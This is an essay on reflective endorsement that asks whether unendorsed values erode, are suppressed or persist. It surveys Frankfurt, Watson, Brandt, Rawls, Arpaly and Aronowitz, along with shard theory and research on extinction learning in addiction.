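# Reflective endorsement and the survival of learned values

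## What it means for a value to be unendorsed, and to erode

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own values after considering it in light of their other values and beliefs. People do not approve of everything they value. A smoker may want a cigarette every morning and also wish she did not want one. Her craving is a first-order value, a lasting tendency to want, favour or avoid something in the world, like a taste for meat or concern for a friend's welfare. Her wish is a higher-order attitude, because its object is one of her own desires. If she weighs the craving against her health and her hope of seeing her children grow up, and still disapproves of it, the craving is an unendorsed value.

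What happens to an unendorsed value is a factual question, separate from whether the person ought to lose it. One answer, which we can call the filter claim, is that the rest of a person's values act as a filter, gradually weakening any value that fails reflection and leaving the others in place. But a smoker's craving might stay as strong as ever while good self-control keeps the smoker from acting on it, or the smoker might come to endorse the craving. The same question arises for any agent that learns its values, including AI systems. We need to know what endorsement is and what would count as losing a value before evidence can help answer the question.

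### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Much of the later discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) next to his own criticism of it. Frankfurt used a hierarchy of desires to develop an account of free will. He defined a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire.

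A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he couldn't. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for a desire that actually moves a person to act, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". The physician has no such volition about the drug, but the smoker has one about cigarettes, because she wants her concern for her health to decide what she does when someone offers her a packet. Frankfurt calls a creature without any second-order volitions a "wanton". It may be clever about getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it.

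Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he sides with neither. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would not want it to be different.

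Frankfurt stipulates that the craving is equally strong in all three men, so the example cannot show whether taking sides against a desire changes the desire. When a higher-order attitude does affect the craving in his account, it does so through action. The willing addict would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade, and the unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to overcome his. Similarly, a smoker who disapproves of her craving may see a doctor, but her disapproval then weakens the craving only to the extent that the treatment works. How closely real addictions resemble the unwilling addict's is an empirical question.

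A second-order volition also requires less than reflective endorsement does. Frankfurt allows that a person may form one without giving serious thought to what is at stake. A smoker who sees a poster and decides she doesn't want her craving to make her smoke has a second-order volition, though she has hardly reflected.

### Watson's objection and the reply to it

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) argues that a desire carries no special weight just because it is about another desire. Second-order volitions are also desires, so adding them to an inner conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Suppose the smoker wishes to be rid of her craving but also, a little, wishes to remain the sort of person who smokes. She might not care which of these wishes wins, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would raise the same doubt.

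Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He held that it stops when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, because no further question then remains for her to ask. Watson objected that if being decisive just means refusing to consider higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means more than that, Frankfurt has changed the subject from higher-order desires to commitment, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without consulting their desires about desires.

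Frankfurt revised the account in response. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry, he came to define a decisive commitment as one that the agent makes without reservation, feeling no reason to deliberate further. He later appealed to the agent's "satisfaction" with her motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record. These revisions better describe when reflection stops, but they do less to show that the motives it settles on have any authority. In his 1982 introduction, Watson raises the related worry that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions.

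Another reply drops the hierarchy of desires and treats endorsement as the verdict of the agent's other values taken together. Watson's proposal comes close to this. He describes a person's "valuational system" as the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields judgments about what to do, all things considered. The smoker first asks whether smoking is worth it, and her second-order wish for the craving to have no effect follows from her reasons for deciding against it. Marilyn Friedman, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, likewise proposed integrating desires of different orders instead of arranging them in a hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a view, held by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, that locates the agent's standpoint in her most thoroughly integrated psychological states. These approaches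 remain disputed. Sarah Buss has charged endorsement theories in general with a vicious regress, and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defends Watson's version against her.

The filter claim depends on this second reading. If the smoker's disapproval is just one more desire, we have no reason to expect the craving, rather than the disapproval, to give way. If the disapproval sums up her concern for her health, her children, her money and her self-respect, it opposes the craving in many different situations and survives the loss of any one of those concerns, so it has at least the structure a filter would need.

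A person can judge a craving bad every day for thirty years without weakening it, unless some mechanism connects the judgment to the craving's strength. Most writers on autonomy were not trying to identify such a mechanism, though Richard Brandt did predict that some desires would fade under repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. Watson's remarks, if anything, go against the filter claim. He writes that it is essential to appetites and passions that the desires they produce exist and persist independently of the person's judgment of the good. He extends this to upbringing: someone raised to think divorce wicked may keep the aversion after ceasing to see any justification for it. In a footnote he concedes that people can cultivate or eliminate certain appetites, but adds that the resulting desires can still persist whatever the person's values, and compares the process to jumping from an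 aeroplane. His argument is conceptual and uses invented cases, so it makes a good case that a disowned desire can last but doesn't show how often this happens.

On the second reading, a person's other values may conflict about whether to endorse a given value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Edwina Barvosa-Carter regards ambivalence as an inescapable part of much decision-making, particularly for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting commitments. Watson accepts that a person may have conflicts she cannot resolve. The filter claim yields no prediction for such a person, because she has no settled disapproval to act as the filter. Simpler cases can be unclear too. If the smoker met her closest friends on cigarette breaks, some of her other values give her reason to keep the habit, so her craving is only partly unendorsed.

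### Two uses of the word "value"

Some writers would object that a craving for cigarettes is not a value, because they use the word only for what a person endorses. Watson, for example, says that an agent's values are the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, articulate "as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) gives a related but idealised definition, in which values are all and only the things that people in ideal conditions would tend to value.

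In the wide use, a value is anything that steers choice. Watson quotes, and rejects, an example from the philosopher R. B. Perry, who held that being an object of interest gives a thing value, and who counted liking, disliking, desire and aversion as interest. First-order values, as defined above, are values in this wide sense, except that they must last. Watson describes a squash player who, while losing badly, suddenly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. That desire is a passing urge, so it is not a first-order value.

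Under the narrow use of "value", the filter claim is true by definition. Watson says that ends and principles a person disclaims are, self-deception aside, no longer part of her valuational system. So when the smoker disowns her craving, it stops counting as one of her values, and an unendorsed value has failed to survive even though the craving itself is unchanged. The claim that people's values tend to agree with their reflective judgment is therefore a discovery about people only if the writer is using "value" in a broader sense.

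Even the wide use needs Watson's distinction between ranking a value below another and disowning it. He describes two men who both forgo sex. One is a celibate who sees some good in sexual activity but more in abstinence. The other has disowned his inclinations, which he believes are the devil's work, and gives them no weight in deciding what to do. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are a real pleasure but not worth the risk is like the celibate, and she might be sorry to lose the taste for them. Only a smoker who wishes the craving gone has an unendorsed value in the full sense, and the filter claim is about her.

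Watson later decided that two categories were not enough. Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of his collected essays, reports that he came to distinguish motives whose force does not depend on endorsement or caring, things a person cares about, and things she endorses as a project, principle or end. A person can care about something without endorsing it, as when a man still cares about a family feud that he thinks worthless. That attachment is tied to far more of his emotional life than a craving for nicotine is, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

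### What can happen to an unendorsed value

Suppose the smoker disowned her craving at thirty and we meet her again at fifty. At least five things may have happened.

| Outcome | What happens to the value | The smoker at fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | It loses its own strength, and pulls less even when nothing restrains it | On a bad evening, alone, with an open packet on the table, she feels hardly any pull |
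| Suppression | Its strength stays the same, but something keeps it from affecting action | She has not smoked for years; she avoids certain bars, and when a friend lights up the craving is as sharp as ever |
| Absorption | A broader value replaces it and treats it as a special case or a mere means | She concludes that what she wanted was a quiet break from work, and a walk now serves just as well |
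| Plain persistence | Its strength stays the same, and it goes on affecting action | She smokes and regrets it, as she did at thirty |
| Endorsement changes to fit | Its strength stays the same, and her opinion of it moves | She decides that a life with cigarettes suits her, and no longer wishes the craving away |

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a case of plain persistence, and the process in the last row ends with someone like his willing addict. The processes in the table can also follow one another or mix. A craving that the smoker first suppresses may weaken later. Absorption may also be partial, because one desire can have several sources. Watson's example is the desire to eat, which can come from hunger, the wish to be well nourished and the pleasure of eating. If the smoker wanted a cigarette partly because she needed a break and partly because of the nicotine, the walk meets only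 her need for a break. We could test this by giving her the break and seeing whether she still wanted to smoke.

The last row is the easiest to overlook. If a survey found that fifty-year-olds approve of nearly all their values, the reason could be that the values they disowned had eroded, or that they had talked themselves into approving of whatever they still wanted. Watson describes a short-lived version of the second case, in which a desire "colours" a person's judgment while it lasts, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only then. A smoker who calls cigarettes one of life's true pleasures as she lights one has not necessarily changed her mind, because her considered opinion is the one she holds before the craving starts and after it passes.

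### What a good test needs

If the smoker at fifty does not smoke, her behaviour fits three of the five rows. Conduct alone cannot separate erosion from suppression, because a person who suppresses a desire does not act on it even though it is still strong. Watson called acting on a desire a perhaps trivial measure of its strength, since it explains nothing to say that someone acted on a desire because it was the strongest. A test of erosion therefore has to measure the value's strength by something other than how much she smokes. A researcher might light a cigarette in front of her and ask how much she wants it, or observe her when she is tired and thinks nobody is watching. Her own report deserves some suspicion. Frankfurt points out that a person can want something while believing that he does not, and someone who disapproves of a craving has a motive to understate it.

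The researcher needs to take this measurement twice, before the disapproval and well after it. A weak craving is probably easier to disown than a strong one, so a researcher who measured only at the end might find that disowned cravings are weaker and conclude that reflection weakened them, when they were weaker from the start.

Other things change along with the smoker's opinion of her craving. Her friends start to disapprove, her office bans smoking, the price of cigarettes rises, and she gets older. Any of these might reduce the craving, or merely the smoking, in a person who had never reflected on it. Frankfurt's addicts suggest the right comparison, which is to follow willing and unwilling smokers who start with equally strong cravings and live under the same pressures, and see whether the unwilling ones lose more of the craving. A randomized experiment would be better still. Half of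 a group of smokers would work through an exercise that changes their considered view of the craving, while the other half spend the same hours on something neutral. But an exercise powerful enough to change a smoker's considered view will usually also reveal what the experimenter hopes to hear, which brings social pressure back in. The researcher would also have to check that the change of view had happened and had lasted, because a smoker who went back to approving of her craving within a week provides no evidence about the effect of disapproval.

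Finally, the researcher should record what the smokers did about their disapproval. If the unwilling group bought nicotine patches and their cravings fell, their disapproval made a difference only by giving them a reason to seek treatment, and the treatment eroded the cravings. The stronger form of the filter claim would require cravings to weaken even in smokers who disapproved of them but sought no treatment.

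## What philosophers say reflection does to desires

Frankfurt and Watson wanted to know what makes a desire a person's own. Other philosophers have taken positions, sometimes only in passing, on what happens to a desire after a person thinks hard about it. Their views conflict, and several predict a different result from the filter claim.

### When reflection strengthens a value

The earliest of these predictions is that values grow stronger when they pass reflection. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume holds that moral judgement rests on feeling. We approve of a person's kindness because we sympathise with the people it benefits, by which he means that we tend to catch their pleasures and pains. When someone learns this about herself, Hume writes, her moral sense "must certainly acquire new force" when it reflects on itself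 and approves of the principles it comes from. She admires the concern for others that gave rise to her feelings about right and wrong, and her admiration adds to those feelings.

Hume's account implies that a value grows stronger when a person learns where it came from and approves of the source. He says that people who trace the moral sense to an original instinct can still defend virtue but lack this advantage, presumably because a bare instinct gives them less to admire. The converse, which he does not state there, would be that a value weakens when a person disapproves of its source. In that case, a smoker who learned that her taste for cigarettes began with an advertising campaign would enjoy them less.

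In *The Sources of Normativity*, the text of lectures she gave in 1992, Christine Korsgaard (2024) finds a general test in this passage. She calls a mental operation that produces judgements a "faculty", and says that a faculty passes if it gives a favourable verdict when a person applies it to itself. The moral sense passes, but the understanding, which produces our beliefs, fails. In the *Treatise*, a belief is an especially lively idea, and the more we apply the understanding to itself, by asking whether our reasoning is likely to lead us to the truth, the less lively our beliefs become.

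But people who study the sceptical arguments don't gradually stop believing things, and Hume knew this. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he writes that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and he says his own doubts look cold and strained after dinner and a game of backgammon. So his book also contains an example of a disposition that persists despite failing its own test.

Korsgaard asks a different question from ours. When she says that morality might not "survive reflection", she means that we might find no good reason to go on accepting its claims. We could still feel them as strongly as ever. Only Hume's remark about new force concerns how strongly we feel them. He offers no observations to support it, and he introduces the passage by saying that he has plenty of material to bribe the reader's assent, if bribery were proper.

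Self-approval is also easy to achieve. Korsgaard traces the test to Francis Hutcheson. A critic had pointed out to him that we would deplore a moral sense that approved of malice, so we seem to judge our moral sense by some further standard. Hutcheson replied that we can judge it only from points of view we already have, such as benevolence, self-interest or the moral sense itself. But a creature whose moral sense approved of malice could presumably apply the same test and approve of its own moral sense. If approval strengthens a value, it should strengthen cruelty in cruel people as readily as it strengthens kindness in kind people, and which values survive will depend heavily on the ones each person started with.

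The same theory of sympathy gives a reason to expect some rejected values to last. Hume's "sensible knave" cheats only when his cheating will do no noticeable damage to the general practice of honesty. He has thought the matter through and sees no reason to be honest on such occasions. On Korsgaard's reconstruction, he will still feel bad, because other people's opinions of us are contagious. Unless he is very hardened, just knowing that they would hate him if they found out is enough to make him dislike himself, whether or not he thinks morality is justified. His aversion to cheating should therefore persist after he has rejected it, because he lives among people who share it. If he moved to a town where everyone admired clever fraud, the aversion might well fade, but the cause would be his new neighbours rather than his reflection.

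### Weakening a desire with facts

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed account of how reflection might erode a desire. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", a procedure in which a person repeatedly exposes a desire to the relevant facts. Despite its name, it is not a treatment that therapists offer.

Suppose a woman's parents scolded her whenever she played, and as an adult she feels uneasy about any idle afternoon. Brandt is interested in aversions like hers only if they are intrinsic. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that an intrinsic desire or aversion is one that would persist if the person put its object's likely consequences out of her mind. If the woman avoids idleness only because she thinks she will lose her job over it, reassurance from her employer should end the aversion. If she still feels uneasy after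 setting all such worries aside, her aversion is intrinsic.

She now collects information. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt lets her use logic, the accepted science of her day, and facts supported by publicly accessible evidence. She needs only what would affect this aversion, which might include the facts that her parents' scolding reflected their own anxieties, that other families let their children play, and that nobody will punish her now. She then has to bring these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as she can and at an appropriate time, such as when she sits down with a novel and starts to feel uneasy.

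Brandt also says that nobody may reward her, use their prestige to influence her, tell her in evaluative language that rest is good, or put her into an artificially relaxed state. Sennett explains that Brandt saw each of these as a way for someone's values to enter the procedure, and wanted facts and logic to account for any change.

Brandt expected the procedure to work because he thought that aversions like hers rest on learned associations, in her case between play and punishment. He drew on conditioning research, in which a learned response can fade once the expected outcome stops following. He thought that vividly imagining play without punishment would have a similar effect, so that after enough repetitions she would feel less uneasy on an idle afternoon, even with nobody encouraging her to relax. Brandt calls the aversion irrational if it fades and rational if it survives.

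This does not depend on her disapproving of her unease. Brandt would expect it to fade even if she were proud of it and saw it as a sign of seriousness. A smoker who hates her craving but has no illusions about cigarettes may have nothing to gain from his procedure. Brandt's filter removes desires that cannot withstand the facts, while the filter claim is about desires that a person disapproves of, so the two agree only to the extent that people disapprove of the desires that information would dissolve.

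Sennett objects that many troublesome desires seem unaffected by information. A compulsive eater may be fully aware of the danger to his health. An alcoholic may still want to drink after losing his family, his job and his friends, even though these losses have exposed him to the facts about as vividly as possible. Under Brandt's definition, these desires are rational because they survive. A defender could answer that these men have not really taken in the facts. Sennett replies that this answer is either speculation without evidence or assumes what the defender needs to prove.

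Brandt accepted that some desires may resist every attempt at extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett thinks this shows that the definition is wrong. He suggests that we might instead call a desire irrational if the facts would alter it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. Under either definition, the resistant desires matter here because Brandt, who had more reason than most to believe that reflection filters desires, allowed that some may survive unchanged whatever the person knows.

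Brandt's definition raises the same problem as the narrow use of the word "value". If an irrational desire is by definition one that would fade on exposure to the facts, nobody can discover that irrational desires fade, because the definition already guarantees it. A testable prediction has to identify beforehand which desires will fade. Brandt did describe four general types of mistaken desire. One type is a desire exaggerated by early deprivation, which would cover a passion for wealth in someone who grew up poor. We could find such people, have them follow the procedure, and see whether they cared less about money afterwards.

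In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper doubts that reflecting on a desire's origins would weaken it. Someone who reflects on her early poverty may congratulate herself on how far she has come and want wealth even more, or the desire may lie too deep in her character to shift. Piper also discusses a worry that Brandt's test condemns too much, since we can imagine almost any conditioned desire shrinking a little under enough reminders. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it". Piper finds no real distinction here, because "would" still describes a hypothetical case. That complaint seems too strong for a factual inquiry. We know what would happen to a glass if it fell because we have watched similar glasses fall, and we could learn about desires in the same way. But Brandt's answer doesn't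 address the case of an alcoholic whose desire the reminders do not diminish at all.

Brandt's evidence was indirect. He noticed that many successful therapies include a stage where the patient confronts relevant facts, and he inferred that facts can change desires. Sennett objects that Brandt was not entitled to isolate the cognitive elements of treatments that contained much else, and that he neglected cases in which several causes are each enough to produce the change. If a patient hears the facts from a therapist she admires, practises relaxation and receives praise for every step, we cannot tell from her improvement what the facts would have done alone.

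### When the attitude or the principle gives way

Brandt's procedure is supposed to act on the desire itself. David Lewis's account of value suggests that reflection may instead change a person's attitude to the desire. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. He describes a thoughtful addict who desires his drugged daze but very much wants to be rid of that desire, so he does not value the daze. Lewis holds that the ideal conditions for deciding whether to value something are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A smoker who pictures in detail what her mornings would be like if she had no interest in cigarettes may come to wish much more firmly that she were that person.

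Lewis's account implies that vivid imagination can change what the smoker wants to want. It does not imply that her craving will change, and his example of the addict would be odd if valuing reliably changed desire to match. Brandt and Lewis both rely on vivid thought, so a researcher could compare their accounts by measuring the smoker's craving and her opinion of it before and after the same exercise. On Brandt's theory, the craving could weaken if it depends on associations that thinking about the facts can break. A change in her opinion alone would be enough for Lewis's account. The exercise might even backfire, because picturing a cigarette in order to reject it may make her want one.

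John Rawls described a process in which a person may revise her principles, whereas so far we have assumed that she would revise only the values they condemn. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he calls the end point of this process "reflective equilibrium". A person begins with her considered judgements about justice, those she makes calmly and with some confidence, when she is not frightened and does not stand to gain. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she may revise either, and she keeps revising until they fit. Rawls contrasts this with astronomy, in which we cannot change the movements of the planets to suit a more attractive theory.

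Imagine a man who believes that a son must always obey his father, but who also thinks that his friend was right to marry against his father's wishes. He could decide that sympathy for his friend had misled him, or that a son's duty to obey ends when he grows up. If we knew only that the principle and the judgement conflicted, we could not say which he would still hold a year later. The best guess would be whichever he held with more confidence. Rawls thought that people are so sure of some judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, that they treat them as provisional fixed points which any principle must fit.

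When people reflect on their values, they may revise their principles to fit a value as well as the reverse, so a value that starts out unendorsed may end up endorsed without having changed. From the outside, this looks much like rationalisation. A smoker who revises her principles about health until they permit cigarettes has also made her principles fit her desires. We might tell rationalisation from genuine reflection by asking her about cases in which she has nothing to gain, such as whether her teenage son should take up smoking.

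Rawls was writing about judgements of justice, and people can revise a judgement in a way they cannot revise a craving. He also distinguished two versions of the process. In the modest version, a person considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks and smooths out a few irregularities. In the ambitious version, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with the arguments for each, and her sense of justice may or may not change radically. How much of her outlook survives may therefore depend on how many alternatives she considers.

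### Values that last without endorsement

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn never reaches equilibrium. Huck has grown up in a slave state and believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on Huck's raft is black or white, and Huck tells them he is white. Huck then feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

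Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck doesn't give Jim up because he has come to see him as a person much like himself. This happens as they travel together and Huck hears about Jim's hopes and fears, though he never turns it into a belief about slavery. Arpaly thinks that the reading on which a soft heart simply overcame Huck's judgement gives him too little credit. On her account, his sympathy responds to what really matters in the situation, so the value he disowns is better than the principles he endorses.

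If Arpaly is right about people like Huck, experience can build up a value while its owner's reflection goes on condemning it. Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, and he decides that in future he will do whatever comes handiest. He stops consulting the principle that he should turn Jim in, but he doesn't revise it. In Rawls's process, Huck's sympathy might have led him to change his mind about slavery, but Huck never counts it as a judgement that could correct anything.

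A defender of the filter claim could reply that endorsement depends on all of a person's values taken together. Huck's sympathy may then have plenty of support from his loyalty, his liking for Jim and his dislike of meanness. Only his conscience, which is one part of him, would not endorse it, so its survival would be no surprise. This is a fair reply, but Huck would sincerely tell anyone who asked that he disapproved of what he had done. If we cannot take his word for which of his values he endorses, a researcher cannot test the filter claim simply by asking people which of their values they approve of. Huck is also a character in a novel, so his story can only show that such a person is imaginable.

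Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a less obvious way that learned values can survive. Her invented character Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law. She is now an atheist and explicitly rejects rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. Yet she still sets Shabbat apart when she plans her week, counts each day from sunset, and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. The old categories influence what she does, because someone who asked "spicy or not?" might end up eating something else.

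Aronowitz explains this with ideas from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Before such an agent can learn how good an action is, something has to divide the world into situations and options. A designer could choose a division that suits the agent's goals by calculating the value of the representation, VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c), where c is a way of dividing the world, U(π_c) is the expected benefit of acting on a plan made with that division, and C(c) is a measure of the resources needed to use it. A machine for trimming a hedge maze would get categories for the height and length of hedges. If its designer gave it a new goal, the same calculation would yield new categories.

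People don't seem to recalculate in this way. Aronowitz cites research in which participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction. This difference matches how the two languages describe motion and has no obvious connection with what the viewers wanted. She adds that stored memories are often slow to change, and that rebuilding one's categories after every change of mind would take a lot of work, which would be wasted if one later changed back. She therefore predicts that a disavowed value can remain in a person's categories after their conscious wants have changed. She knows of no study that has tested this directly, and surveys would be needed to find out how many former believers resemble Masha.

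It is debatable whether what survives in Masha is a value. Aronowitz says that it is, and that Masha is ambivalent because she still cares in one sense, but not in another, about mixing meat and dairy. Part of her argument concerns Hamza, who wants to protect birds but, when shopping for windows, sorts them into single-pane and double-pane. He knows that a visible coating does more to keep birds safe, but he never thinks to ask about it. If he kept overlooking birds, we would begin to doubt how much he cared about them. That seems right, since caring about something involves noticing what affects it. But drawing a distinction doesn't show that someone cares about it, since a doctor can sort her patients into smokers and non-smokers without wanting to smoke.

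To tell whether Masha still holds a first-order value, we would need to know whether she feels any reluctance when a friend serves her a cheeseburger. If she doesn't, her attachment to the rule has eroded and only a habit of thought remains. That habit may still matter later. Aronowitz also describes Zaid, a man who has no interest in birds but spends so much time planning things with his bird-loving brother that he picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, and that changes in people's categories can change what they find rewarding. Masha's old categories might likewise lead her back to some of her old concerns one day.

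### Different ways of reflecting

All these accounts compare a value with what a person would think of it on reflection, but people can reflect in many ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that different procedures may lead the same person to endorse different values, and that it is hard to say which procedure is right. He imagines an altruist who learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If she reads it as part of her reflection, she will come to approve of selfishness and see her old concern for others as naive. Otherwise, she will go on approving of altruism.

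We might insist that proper reflection includes all the relevant information, in which case she has to read the book. But the order in which she learns things could still affect which desires she ends up with. So could the form in which she learns them, and Velleman asks how a person following Brandt's procedure should represent the facts to herself. A smoker could learn the risks of smoking from a table of death rates or from an hour at the bedside of a man with lung cancer, and the two would probably affect her differently.

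Another option is to let the person choose how to reflect. Carlsmith points out that she may be as torn about this as she is about what to value. Asking which procedure she would choose after reflecting properly is circular, because "reflecting properly" is what we were trying to explain. Later approval doesn't settle the question either, because the egoist who has finished the novel will probably be as pleased with her decision as the altruist who refused to open it.

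Carlsmith allows that many procedures may converge, or at least reject some of the same things. Few procedures are likely to leave a smoker approving of smoking forty cigarettes a day. Where they don't converge, "unendorsed" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the procedure, and the filter claim makes a different prediction for each. A researcher who chose the procedure after seeing which values had lasted could probably find one that endorsed them all.

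## How a learned desire weakens or survives when the rest of the mind opposes it

Brandt's mechanism works through facts a person calls to mind, whether or not she disapproves of the desire. Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, comes closer to giving a mechanism for the filter claim because it describes how a person's desires compete. Pope and Turner wanted to explain how people come to care about things like friends and honesty, partly in the hope of building AI systems that care about them too. They published the theory as a series of online essays, and it is still a sketch. Even David Udell's sympathetic overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), says the attempt will probably not pan out.

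### How desires form and compete

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, most of the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, so most of what the cortex does must be learned. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects its mistakes, which gives it a model of the world. Third, when something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances. This strengthening is called reinforcement, and the process that picks out which thoughts and actions to strengthen is called "credit assignment".

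Suppose a baby waves his arms and happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar sets off an innate reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens whatever his brain was doing just before, such as noticing a red disc and reaching for it. After enough lollipops, he reaches for every one he sees. Pope and Turner call this kind of learned influence a shard. A shard is active only in certain contexts, but those contexts can multiply as the child's model of the world grows. Years later, the same shard might respond to the thought of a lollipop in the next room.

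Adults have many shards, and most decisions activate several of them. The theory metaphorically describes shards as "bidding" for and against plans. A cigarette shard bids for going outside if its activity makes the smoker more likely to go outside. LawrenceC, who summarized and appraised the theory, explains that reinforcement also shapes the bids. If remembering the taste of juice has often led a child to a plan that got her juice, the memory tends to come up when it is useful. On this reading, a shard does no planning of its own by default and only repeats what has worked.

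In these terms, thousands of rewarding cigarettes built the smoker's craving, and her disapproval of it consists largely of bids from shards concerned with her health, her children and her money. Those shards respond to predicted consequences, so they can oppose a desire before it has formed. Udell describes a student who turns down a prestigious law school because he dislikes a selfish streak in himself and expects a career in corporate law to reward it. Udell thinks most people avoid heroin for much the same reason. They expect that it would be enormously rewarding and that they would then neglect everything else they care about.

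The smoker already has her craving, so her other values need some way of removing it. The most obvious way is to outweigh it every time, so that she never smokes, smoking never rewards her, and the craving fades. One writer on shard theory claims that a taste for sweets will "atrophy and die out" if a concern for health and a fear of dentists suppress it too many times. If he is right, the strong form of the filter claim is true, since the smoker's craving would fade without treatment just because her other values kept outweighing it. But he does not explain why a desire should weaken when nothing happens to it.

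### Why a perfect veto might preserve a desire

Reinforcement explains why a desire that leads to reward grows, and it can also explain why one that leads to disappointment weakens. Turner imagines someone licking a red lollipop that turns out to taste foul. Credit assignment then weakens the thoughts that came before the lick, such as "it looks good" and "I'm going to lick it". But it cannot penalise thoughts that, as Turner puts it, "do not get thunk at all".

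Turner was making a different point, that if a villain tied someone to a chair and stimulated his reward circuits to corrupt him, the victim could in principle protect his values by imagining vividly enough that he was saving a puppy. The reward would then strengthen his kindness. But the same reasoning suggests a way starvation could fail. If the smoker's other values keep her from ever considering a cigarette, there is no thought for a bad experience to weaken, and her craving could remain as strong as it was on the day she stopped.

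Udell gives the example of a man who alternates between binge drinking and carefully staying away from bars. He suggests that the man's other shards hold an alcoholic shard in check by keeping him away from anything to do with alcohol, and that when the man comes across a drink anyway, the alcoholic shard activates and takes over. This is suppression, and it lasts only as long as the man can control his surroundings. Nothing in the example implies that the weeks of avoidance weakened his desire to drink.

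A person might also keep a desire from being reinforced without blocking the act. Turner says that when a friend compliments his writing, he expects the pleasure to strengthen his desire for approval, so he dwells on the careful thinking that went into the piece, hoping credit assignment will strengthen that instead. Similarly, a smoker who still took cigarette breaks could try dwelling on the conversation during them. Turner admits he has no tight argument that the technique works and practises it on a hunch. Even if it works, it might only stop the desire from growing.

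Disuse could still weaken a desire for some other reason. The brain might lose connections that it rarely uses, or reuse them for something else. But this would be an addition to shard theory, because it isn't part of the theory's three assumptions.

### What extinction requires

Psychologists use a standard procedure called extinction to weaken a learned response. *Minding the Gap*, a review of treatments for addiction, distinguishes two forms. In one, a person encounters a cue, such as an ashtray, without the drug that used to accompany it. In the other, operant extinction, the person or animal performs the learned act without getting the usual reward.

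Both forms need an unrewarded experience. One reader of Pope and Turner's essays imagines someone who no longer enjoys cake after surgery on her mouth. She knows this, but she still craves cake whenever she sees it, and the craving stops only after she has eaten many disappointing slices. A smoker who abstains has no such disappointments. *The impact of temporal distribution on fear extinction learning* (2025) mentions a suggestion that extinction may not happen if an expectation is firm and the person protects it from contradiction. Abstinence can provide that protection, so after thirty years without smoking, the smoker may still expect a cigarette to be delicious because she has never had a disappointing one.

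Every time she sits near an ashtray without smoking, she gets some extinction from exposure to the cue, but no operant extinction. It is unclear how much this helps. Most of the animal research behind exposure treatments for addiction used operant extinction, and *Minding the Gap* found only two studies that tested whether exposure to cues alone reduced drug seeking.

Extinction also seems to leave the original learning in place. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) draws on many years of his laboratory's experiments with boxes that look, smell and feel different and stand in different rooms. An animal that has stopped responding after extinction in one box may start again when moved to another, an effect called renewal. Bouton concludes that the animal has learned to inhibit the response in a particular context and has not unlearned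 it.

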